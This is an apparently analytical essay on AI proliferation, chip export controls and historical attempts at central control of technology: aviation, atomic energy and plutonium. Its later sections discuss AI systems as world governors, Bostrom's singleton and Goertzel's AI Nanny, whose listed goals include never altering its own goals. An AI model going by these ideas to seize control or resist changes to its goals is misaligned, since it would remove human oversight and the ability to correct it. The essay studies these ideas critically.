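Open release is also a choice, and companies sometimes change their minds. Meta published its Llama models but kept its newer Muse Spark closed. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, says companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews towards business. In August 2026 Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model, so the caution doesn't seem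 to have delayed its open release for long.

The main deliberate attempt to slow the spread is American control of chip exports. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The rules did not keep Chinese developers away from the frontier, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows, partly because developers could rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. But the rules seem to have left them short of computing power, though other causes, such as less money, may also contribute. Researchers at Moonshot were shocked when Interconnects' author joked to them that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand high-end chips to use.

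A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the rented chips. It requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent, another large Chinese developer, has said its next model will be delayed.

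This is the best evidence so far that the controls are having an effect, but it is recent and much of it comes from anonymous sources. The forecast for Moonshot also depends on a total loss of access that has not happened. Chips only partly explain Z.ai's delay, which one source also blamed in part on better safeguards against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that those safeguards would have an effect sooner because developers use other models' outputs mainly to refine a finished model. Limits on computing power would do more damage to the long training runs behind a new flagship model.

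Developers can partly adapt. While GLM-5.5 was held up, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times that size. Z.ai and DeepSeek are also working with the Chinese technology company Huawei on systems that use its chips, which are far weaker than Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Huawei's coming chip can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's latest. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs near the level of leading Western developers.

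So the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. If the curbs on distillation also hold, the gap could widen to nine months, from three to six, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware. That would be a large relative increase, but nine months is still a short time.

### Two different claims

The expected spread of AI is a reason for central control only if someone can stop it. If no one can, that is a reason to give up on a monopoly and, at most, police how people use the technology.

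People on both sides sometimes confuse the two claims. Supporters of control may stress that the spread is unstoppable, to show that the matter is urgent, and then propose to stop it. According to Axios's summary, for example, Dario Amodei and the employees who want to pace AI development fear that powerful capabilities will spread faster than companies or governments can contain them. Taken literally, that would be an argument against trying to contain them. Opponents of regulation make the opposite mistake when they conclude from a Chinese company's release of a good model that precautions at American companies are pointless. Mowshowitz complains that people cite the AI already released as a reason to release more powerful AI.

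Amodei's proposals avoid most of this confusion. In July 2026 he said that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island*. A ban would come too late for models that anyone can already download, while the chip controls he favours could affect models that nobody has trained yet. The two claims about spread can both be true if they are about different models.

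### What to do if AI is going to spread

Someone who expects powerful AI to reach many people can respond in three ways.

One way to stop the spread is for the leading country or company to seize control first, using its advantage to stop others before they catch up. This plan depends on how long the lead lasts. The public lead over the best open model was about three months in December 2026. Even if the private lead is two or three times as long, the leader would have little time to turn better software into power over foreign laboratories. That might be enough time if an intelligence explosion made the leader vastly stronger in a few months. Otherwise the leader would need threats or force, and a rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to speed up.

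Another response is to slow the spread and use the time to build defences. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argued for this in a 2025 essay against relying on non-proliferation to prevent the misuse of AI. She describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when a dangerous capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. She thinks trying to prevent wide availability permanently would fail or require ever more invasive controls, because the computing power needed for any given capability keeps falling. But the first developers give the rest of society advance notice, which it can use to prepare.

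Suppose hospitals need 12 months to secure their systems against a new kind of automated attack, but an open model will be able to carry it out six months from now. The hospitals will be exposed for six months. If chip controls delay the model by three months and a well-funded repair programme shortens the hospitals' work by three, the exposure disappears. Neither measure would be enough alone, and the controls would achieve nothing if the hospitals didn't use the extra time to secure their systems.

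AISI makes a similar point about cybersecurity. It treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare using the closed ones. But defenders can lose that advantage if attackers use a security fix to find the vulnerability before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks within that time, for roughly $1,000 each.

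Toner's plan also requires someone to notice the capability early and the first developer to keep the model closed. If the first model able to design a dangerous virus were open, there would be no buffer. Some defences may take longer to build than any plausible delay.

The last response is to accept the spread and adapt without trying to slow it. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies think powerful hacking tools can no longer be limited to well-meaning users. That is reasonable for tools that are already public, but it doesn't mean governments should stop trying to delay the next ones. A delay would give organisations more time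 to repair their systems.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The American government's attempt to control encryption is the usual example of a hopeless effort to stop software from spreading. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies freely export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

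The controls failed partly because the mathematics had been public since the 1970s, and programs that used it were small and ran on ordinary home computers. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released one such program, PGP, for free, and copies soon left the country over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer.

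Foreign companies also wrote their own products. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that the export restrictions lost them sales without keeping encryption from foreign buyers. The 40-bit keys had also become easy to break. In 1995 a French researcher found one in about eight days using spare computer time at several institutions. The government had offered a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal permission obtain the key, but hardly anyone bought it. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code could be protected speech, though the court later agreed to rehear the case. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

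They did have some effect before that. For much of the decade, the standard web browser downloaded outside North America had only weak encryption. Someone who cared could get PGP, but most people used what came with the browser. Such controls work better against casual users than determined ones, which is a problem if the worry is a terrorist group. They might still hinder a novice who would give up if the dangerous tool weren't easy to find and use.

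Once AI weights are public, they are as hard to call back as the encryption program PGP was. But training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A government that wants to stop a rival frontier model can therefore start with a few factories, whereas stopping PGP meant stopping anyone with a computer and a mathematics textbook. This makes advanced chips, like enriched uranium, easier to control than software.

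Chips also matter after a model has spread. One copy of PGP protected its owner's messages about as well as a thousand copies would have. With AI, someone who has downloaded a model can run thousands of copies at once in a large data centre, but very few on a single server. Chip controls could therefore limit the scale of misuse even after they had failed to stop people from getting the model.

The main weakness in this comparison is that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Chip controls can keep the newest capabilities scarce for a time, but each will eventually need so little computing power that the controls can't contain it. Encryption had already reached that point when the government tried to control it.

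### Is inevitability a self-serving assumption?

Some critics reject talk of inevitability as technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argue that a speculative belief that AGI will arrive turns into a fixed assumption that constrains every other policy. In their view, superintelligence should be treated as one possible result of policy, which people may promote or avoid. Once everyone accepts that it is coming, the debate narrows to how to align it and leaves out what kinds of AI people want and who should build them.

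They mainly dispute that the development of AGI is inevitable, but their criticism also applies to the spread of existing models. Companies gain from the belief in inevitability. A developer that regards a technology as unstoppable doesn't have to defend building it, and a company that sells closed models may benefit if the government decides that only a few firms are safe enough to have such models.

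The critics overstate their case in places. As an example of determinism, they quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that current trends in AI would have to effectively grind to a halt for business to go on as usual. MacAskill and Moorhouse were making a forecast based on trends in investment and research, and they said what would have to change for it to be wrong, so the quote doesn't show that they consider the outcome inevitable.

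A better reply to the critics is that competition drives the spread, whether or not the competitors believe it is inevitable. Moonshot gains customers and attention by giving away its weights. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models, and its chief executive led the campaign against restrictions on open models. According to @IT, the Chinese government treats open-weight models as a means to lead the world in AI by 2030 and supports their developers, partly through an $8 billion fund.

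Competition also means that one company's restraint does little to prevent the spread of powerful AI. Suppose ten developers can build a dangerous model and each has a 20% chance of releasing the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 89%. If one developer never releases the weights, the chance falls only to 87%. If chip controls reduced the number of capable developers to three, the chance would fall to 49%.

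None of those ten companies can prevent the release by acting alone, so for each of them it is in a sense inevitable. But a rule that bound all ten could prevent it, which is why employees of competing laboratories have asked governments to act. The competition argument therefore supports the weaker claim that AI will spread unless someone stops it.

It also shows that stopping publication would depend on the Chinese government. The American government can make it harder for Moonshot to train a model, but only Beijing could order the company not to publish it, and for now Beijing is paying developers to publish their models.

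## What happened when earlier movements sought central control of aircraft and atomic energy?

Any rule that stopped the spread of powerful AI would need the consent of rival governments. Governments debated similar rules for aircraft in the 1930s and for atomic energy in 1946, and failed to agree both times. In the 1970s, people in democracies had a related debate about whether guarding the plutonium from nuclear power stations would turn a free country into a police state.

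### An air force for the League of Nations

By the 1920s many Europeans expected the next war to begin with fleets of bombers destroying whole cities. Aircraft crossed frontiers easily, and few people thought there was any defence against them. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through".

Under a ban on bombers, a country could still build up its airlines and convert large airliners into bombers when war came. Many campaigners therefore concluded that an international authority had to take over civil aviation as well. In *Technological Internationalism* (2021), a short summary of his research, the historian Waqar Zaidi describes the proposals that circulated around the 1932 disarmament conference in Geneva. States would hand over their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, and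 keep only light aircraft. The League would run its own airline and use its own air force to enforce international law and arms control.

The French government proposed a version of this to the conference. The British government wanted an exception so it could keep bombing rebels in remote parts of its empire. Germany walked out in October 1933, nine months after Hitler came to power, and the talks collapsed the following year.

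In *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, Zaidi shows that these campaigners both admired and feared the aeroplane. They hoped that advanced weapons in the right hands would keep the peace without mass armies. They described bombing by an international force as police work and drew on the British experience of controlling colonial peoples from the air. Britain and the United States were spending heavily on aviation for their own military advantage, and Zaidi finds that the wish for international order went along with this kind of national enthusiasm. The League's bombers would have defended liberal states against countries that wanted to overturn the peace settlement, and a German could reasonably have seen them as British and French air power in the League's name.

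The idea came back during the Second World War. Under Article 45 of the United Nations Charter, members are to keep national air force units ready for joint action, but the United Nations never formed an air force. At a conference in Chicago in 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of the main air routes, but the other governments rejected this. The conference led instead to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards but does not own airliners.

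The campaigners were right that bombers would destroy cities, and bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the war. But they underestimated air defence. In 1940, radar and fast fighters gave Britain protection that hardly anyone had expected in 1932.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

After Hiroshima, the hopes people had placed in an international air force shifted to central control of atomic energy. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, and the American government asked five consultants to work out what it might propose there. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, did much of the thinking.

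Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered a treaty banning atomic bombs, with inspectors to check compliance, but unanimously rejected it after seven weeks. The main difficulty was that making fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs involves largely the same steps. If a country could lawfully enrich uranium (concentrate the rare form that sustains a chain reaction), inspectors would have to find out what it intended to do with the product.

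They estimated that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students. They would also need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, since they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. But Barnard and colleagues doubted that first-rate scientists would take a job auditing and looking for bad faith. And as long as rival nations ran the plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

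Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Most people know the document as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the State Department official who oversaw the work. Under its proposals the Authority would:

- own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries
- own and run every plant that produced material suitable for bombs
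- do its own research on atomic explosives, so that nobody else could get ahead of it
- license safer activities, such as small research reactors, and lease the fuel for them

This made the inspectors' task much easier. If the Authority alone may mine uranium, any other uranium mine breaks the rules, and inspectors no longer have to judge its owner's intentions. The Authority could also attract good scientists, because most of its work would be building and discovering things.

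The consultants planned for the possibility that the arrangement would break down. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if every government seized the plants on its own soil, none would gain a decisive lead. A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. When the American plan was presented at the United Nations, its presenter estimated that a country might need about a year to make a bomb after seizing a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. The scheme would therefore have given other countries time to respond, but it could not have guaranteed that nobody would build a bomb.

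Two of its technical assumptions turned out to be wrong. Oppenheimer hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another form of the same element, so that it would still produce power but would not explode. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that other scientists attacked this idea as soon as it became public, and it never worked out. The consultants had also assumed that usable uranium was scarce. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, notes that by the 1950s geologists had found much more of it, and controlling every mine was no longer practical.

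### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed several of them. He left mining and refining to private industry. When he presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the Commission on 14 June, he also called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto United Nations action against itself, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the atomic rules.

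Some on Baruch's own side thought the fight over the veto was a waste of effort. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be war, and a UN veto would not stop other countries from going to war. But Baruch publicly made so much of the veto that he could hardly compromise later.

The order of events was a more serious obstacle. The Authority would survey the world's uranium early on, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock only once the system was working. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained to Truman that the Soviets had only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium deposits. Under the plan, they would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn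 at that point having given up very little.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Like Baruch's plan, Gromyko's put the first large risk on the other side, because the United States would have had to disarm with no reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building bombs.

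The Soviets had other reasons to object. American allies held most of the seats at the United Nations, and a Soviet physicist who advised the delegation expected the Authority to be American in practice. Inspectors' maps of Soviet atomic plants would also have shown an attacker where to strike. But Stalin probably would not have accepted any version of the plan. He had committed himself to a Soviet bomb in August 1945. Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

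By the end of the year American allies were losing patience too. According to Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had made it known that they disliked American inflexibility, and only Australia and Brazil supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. On 30 December the Commission adopted his principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. But the Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

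### Secrecy, public opinion and cynical support

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the talks. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet Union like a mortal threat. In their view, an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content to be the junior power.

They do think secrecy made decisions worse. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said after the war that the Soviets would need 20 years to catch up. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior scientific administrators, had estimated in 1944 that another country could do so in three or four. But secrecy rules prevented an open argument, and people assumed that Groves knew best because he had seen the most secrets. The same rules misled the armed forces, whose war plan of January 1946 called for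 196 atomic bombs when the United States had about seven. Negotiators who believed in a 20-year monopoly had little reason to make painful concessions.

Public opinion on the atomic bomb was mixed. In polls from September 1945, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. Voter pressure helped commit Truman to the principle of international control. When newspapers revealed a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, support for it fell, even among scientists.

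Many who backed the plan in public never expected it to work. Some officials wanted to look as if they were dealing with the bomb, or to make sure the Soviets were blamed if the plan failed. Their support was valuable because they held high office, but they dropped the plan as soon as it called for real concessions. A government's official adoption of a radical plan is therefore weak evidence that it is willing to carry the plan out.

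Lilienthal later changed his mind about the approach. In a 1963 lecture, which Zaidi quotes, he said that "our obsession with the Atom drove us to seek a Grand Solution". He had come to think that atomic energy posed more than one problem and had no single answer.

### Russell's ultimatum

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted a world authority, but he did not think the Soviet Union would join it voluntarily. He expected sovereign states to go on fighting wars, and he thought the next war might destroy civilisation once both sides had atomic bombs. He believed that only a world government with a monopoly of major weapons could prevent this, and that the United States could impose one only during the few years when it alone had the bomb. He therefore argued that the United States should threaten war to make the Soviet Union join.

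Russell expected the Soviets to give in. Zaidi and Dafoe quote a listener who later recalled him calling for an outright attack in one speech, but scholars dispute whether he ever meant more than a threat. For some years Russell denied that he had held such views. In a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had, and said he did not repent. By then both sides had hydrogen bombs, and he was president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

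The threat would have been weaker than it looked. The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later, and its planners did not know where many of the targets were. The country had also sent most of its soldiers home. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that a war would have killed millions of Soviet people and left the Soviet army in control of Europe for at least a year. If Stalin had defied the threat, the United States would have had to fight that war or back down.

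Russell's prediction of an inevitable war has also been wrong so far. The two powers came close in 1962, over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and luck probably helped them avoid it. Still, a government that had acted on his certainty in 1948 might have started a war because of a forecast that has not come true in more than 75 years.

### The weaker system that lasted

In a 1953 speech, President Eisenhower offered to share civil nuclear technology with countries that promised not to make weapons. The speech led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but does not own the world's mines or reactors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states keep their nuclear weapons and promise to negotiate about disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections, but may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

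| Plan | Who owns the dangerous plants | When the United States gives up its bombs | Who punishes violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, 1946 | The Authority | At a later stage, with no date | Left open |
| Baruch, 1946 | The Authority, with private mining and refining | Once the control system is working | The United Nations, without a veto |
| Gromyko, 1946 | National governments | Within three months of the treaty taking effect | Each country, under its own laws |
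| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | National governments, under inspection | No date, only a promise to negotiate | The Security Council, with the veto |

This is close to the arrangement that Lilienthal's consultants had called hopeless, in which governments run the plants and inspectors check them. It has done better than they predicted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

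Along with the treaty, American and Soviet protection helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons by giving many countries less reason to build them. Failures of the kind the consultants foresaw still occurred. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. None of these restraints stopped the main arms race, which, as Summerscales notes, produced well over 50,000 weapons.

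So the weaker system mostly dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons and left the great powers' arsenals alone, which was probably why those powers accepted it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. From then on, both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Baruch's earlier proposal, by contrast, had asked the Soviets to give up the arms race while they were behind.

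### Who would guard the plutonium?

In the early 1970s the American nuclear industry planned to reprocess its used fuel, chemically separating out the plutonium so that reactors could burn it. It also hoped to build breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The industry expected to ship many tonnes of plutonium around the country every year.

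In a 1972 article, "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote that nuclear scientists had made "a Faustian bargain with society". They offered almost unlimited energy, and in return society had to supply careful guardians for as long as the danger lasted. Half of any amount of plutonium remains after 24,000 years, far longer than any government has lasted. Weinberg compared the guardians to a priesthood, and noted that the armed forces already had something like one for nuclear weapons. He thought the bargain was worth making, and later proposed grouping reactors on a few permanent sites, where experienced staff could look after them.

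In "Policing Plutonium", a 1975 law review article, Russell Ayres predicted that the authorities guarding plutonium would want informers, wiretaps, background checks on workers and secret surveillance of possible thieves. He also expected that as the amount of plutonium grew, so would the pressure to weaken the courts and legislatures that restrain the police. He thought that if someone stole enough for a bomb, the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to find it would be overwhelming.

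The political theorist Langdon Winner made Ayres's warning part of a general argument in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". He distinguished the claim that a technology requires a particular kind of political arrangement from the claim that it merely fits well with one, which people often confuse. He thought the atomic bomb clearly required a strict chain of command, because nobody can safely leave its use to open debate among the people who handle it.

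A country does not have to be run the way its military runs the bomb, and Winner noted that democracies try to keep those methods out of the rest of political life. He was less sure that they could do this with plutonium in ordinary commerce, where the guards would have to watch civilians. He conceded that nothing is strictly necessary in a world people have made, but he argued that once a country has built nuclear power plants, people will find it natural to adapt society to what the plants require.

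Later events partly tested Ayres's fear of a trade in plutonium. President Ford halted plans for commercial reprocessing in 1976, largely because of the Indian bomb test, and President Carter deferred it indefinitely the following year. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but no company went ahead because fresh uranium was cheaper. The United States still gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from more than 90 reactors. Their used fuel is stored with the plutonium inside, and for many decades it is so radioactive that a thief would have great difficulty handling it. Large-scale nuclear power therefore did not need the plutonium trade that Ayres feared.

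Carter hoped other countries would follow his example, but most of the important ones did not. France, Britain and Japan went on reprocessing, which makes them a better test of Ayres's prediction. Britain armed a special police force to protect its nuclear sites in 1976 and eventually held about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for more than 20,000 bombs like the one at Nagasaki. In West Germany, which was building a breeder reactor, the domestic intelligence service broke into the home of Klaus Traube, a manager on the project, and planted a microphone because it wrongly suspected him of helping terrorists. Ayres had expected abuses like this. But none of these countries became a police state, and a German magazine exposed the Traube case, causing a national scandal.

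This is good evidence against the claim that a plutonium industry must destroy democracy. It is weaker evidence about what people would accept in an emergency, because no one is known to have stolen enough plutonium for a bomb. The plutonium also stayed at a fairly small number of sites, so the police never had a reason to watch the general population.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways, since it is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real. But she argues that the comparison can still provide useful concepts, show what is likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This defence is fair but limited. Governments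 discussed the Baruch Plan seriously, which shows that they can discuss such proposals but gives no reason to expect a revived version to succeed.

Economically, AI is more like aviation than atomic energy. In 1946 atomic energy had almost no commercial value, so a government that handed over its plants would have lost little income. In 1932 airlines were already useful and a source of national pride, and states would not give them up. AI data centres today are worth far more than airlines were then. Airliners could also be converted into bombers, much as the same AI model can help a chemist design a medicine or a poison, but aeroplanes were easier to see and count than AI models are.

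The most useful idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan was to forbid an activity outright, so that nobody has to judge its purpose. An AI treaty could do the same by reserving very large training runs for one authority. Any other large run would be a violation, even if its owner wanted to cure cancer. Several of the works that Hatz reviews treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium. But she notes that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that the nuclear case has no equivalent to releasing a trained model's weights, which anyone can then copy.

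Copying also undermines the consultants' plan for a breakdown. A government that seized an atomic plant in 1950 would have needed months to make bombs, and its neighbours would have seen the seizure, whereas one that seized an AI authority's data centre would have a working model on the first day. The consultants also wanted their Authority to lead the world in the dangerous science so that it could recognise violations. An AI authority on the same principle would have to build the most powerful AI in the world and risk its escape.

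Baruch's problem with the order of events applies almost unchanged to AI. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think rivals will not regard an agreement as fair if it locks in one nation's lead, and Beijing would see an American plan that asked China to stop first as doing that. The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided the problem because the superpowers had reached rough equality, and because more bombs add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing an advantage. If they are right, the leading states will have less reason to settle for what they have.

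How much of Ayres's warning applies to AI depends on where the models are. A few guarded data centres resemble a few guarded plutonium plants, which democracies have managed with limited damage to civil liberties. Models that can run on millions of private computers are more like plutonium in ordinary homes. A search might recover stolen plutonium but could never account for every copy of a leaked model, so the emergency surveillance that Ayres feared could become permanent.

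## Why would anyone want an AI to do the controlling?

The plans of 1932 and 1946 failed largely because governments did not trust one another or the authority that would have overseen them. Someone who still thinks such an authority is necessary may conclude that a machine could run it better than people could. This idea, step 6 of the argument, is about as old as the electronic computer.

### The governing machine of 1948

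In December 1948, Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar interested in logic, reviewed *Cybernetics* in the newspaper *Le Monde*. The book, by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, was about control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine à gouverner* that the world had almost no true computers at the time, and France had none. Dubarle still thought the new machines would probably matter more than the atomic bomb, and he wondered whether one might govern.

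Dubarle's *machine à gouverner* (governing machine) would collect information on matters such as production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of the population, and work out what would probably happen next. Devices for aiming anti-aircraft guns already predicted where a pilot under fire was likely to fly, even though human behaviour is uncertain. Dubarle also drew on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game and could, without violence, leave everyone else to choose between ruin and cooperation with its plan.

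Dubarle thought existing politicians and institutions were plainly inadequate, but the prospect of replacing them with a machine appalled him. He also doubted that its forecasts would hold, because people react to events and change the rules of the game as they play. Pollsters had just wrongly predicted that President Truman would lose the American election. Dubarle thought the machine's predictions would be stable enough for it to govern well only if most people were either too unaware to resist the skilled players or willing to leave decisions to a privileged few.

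Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. He thought the machine was far too crude to have purposes of its own, so he did not expect it to take over. He feared instead that some people would use such machines to control the rest, or that leaders would govern as if they were machines themselves. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be.

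Wiener also distinguished decision-making machines that can learn from those that cannot. A machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. A learning machine is more like a genie let out of a bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as its makers would have. Wiener's reassurance that machines are crude is less convincing now, but much of AI safety research still addresses the two problems he warned about.

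Dubarle soon played the idea down. According to Triclot, he wrote in the journal *Esprit* in 1950 that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. But Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), which reprints Dubarle's review, treats the health passes scanned at doors during the COVID-19 pandemic as proof that the machine now governs. That stretches the idea a good deal, because ministers and legislators made the rule and the scanners only checked for compliance.

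### Agreements that nobody can break

Dubarle thought a governing machine would have an easier job if the world had a single government. Nick Bostrom's idea of the singleton, a world with a single highest authority, explains what such a government could do that separate states cannot. He was using the word by 1998, when he told an online mailing list he was still looking for a really good definition. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he gives this authority the power to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land.

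A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on others, provided it coordinates the whole world's behaviour. A singleton need not be a single mind or make everyone alike. A superintelligent singleton could limit itself to a few background conditions, such as preventing war, so people might hardly notice it from day to day.

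Any singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. States find this hard. Suppose a country would gain 10 units of advantage from a secret weapons programme that a treaty forbids, and would lose 30 units if other countries caught and punished it. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the programme, the expected loss is 15, so the country is better off complying. But punishing a great power may mean war. If the others would punish it only half the times they caught it, the expected loss falls to 7.5, and the country is better off cheating.

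The threat of punishment generally deters cheating only if the penalty, multiplied by the chances of detection and punishment, exceeds the gain from cheating. Treaties between great powers are weakest on the chance of punishment, which Baruch and Gromyko argued about in 1946. A singleton can make punishment practically certain because nobody is strong enough to resist it.

The argument for central control calls for a single authority, which could be human. Some prefer an AI because it could watch everything at once and need not have the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. Rivals who would never accept each other's officials might also accept an AI they had built together. But each rival would need to verify what the AI was going to do, and no one can yet reliably read an AI's goals from its weights.

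Bostrom says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He points out that when a state adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and reformers can look to more successful countries as models. These checks would be missing if a singleton went bad. He suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by preserving a variety of societies within itself, but they would exist only as long as it allowed them to.

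He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. That trend is weak evidence, because it has never produced a state without rivals and many empires have broken up.

### A nanny for two centuries

Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny is the most detailed design for an AI in this role. He wanted humanity eventually to reach a good "Singularity", a transformation of the world by AI far more intelligent than people. Nobody knew how to do that safely, so in 2011 he proposed a less powerful AI to keep order while people worked it out. Besides its surveillance systems and robots, it would have an explicit set of goals, and it would choose whatever actions it calculated would serve them best. Goertzel listed seven:

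- don't alter these goals
- don't rapidly change its own general intelligence
- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help abolish disease, involuntary death, and shortages of things like food and housing
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its other jobs
- don't do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance
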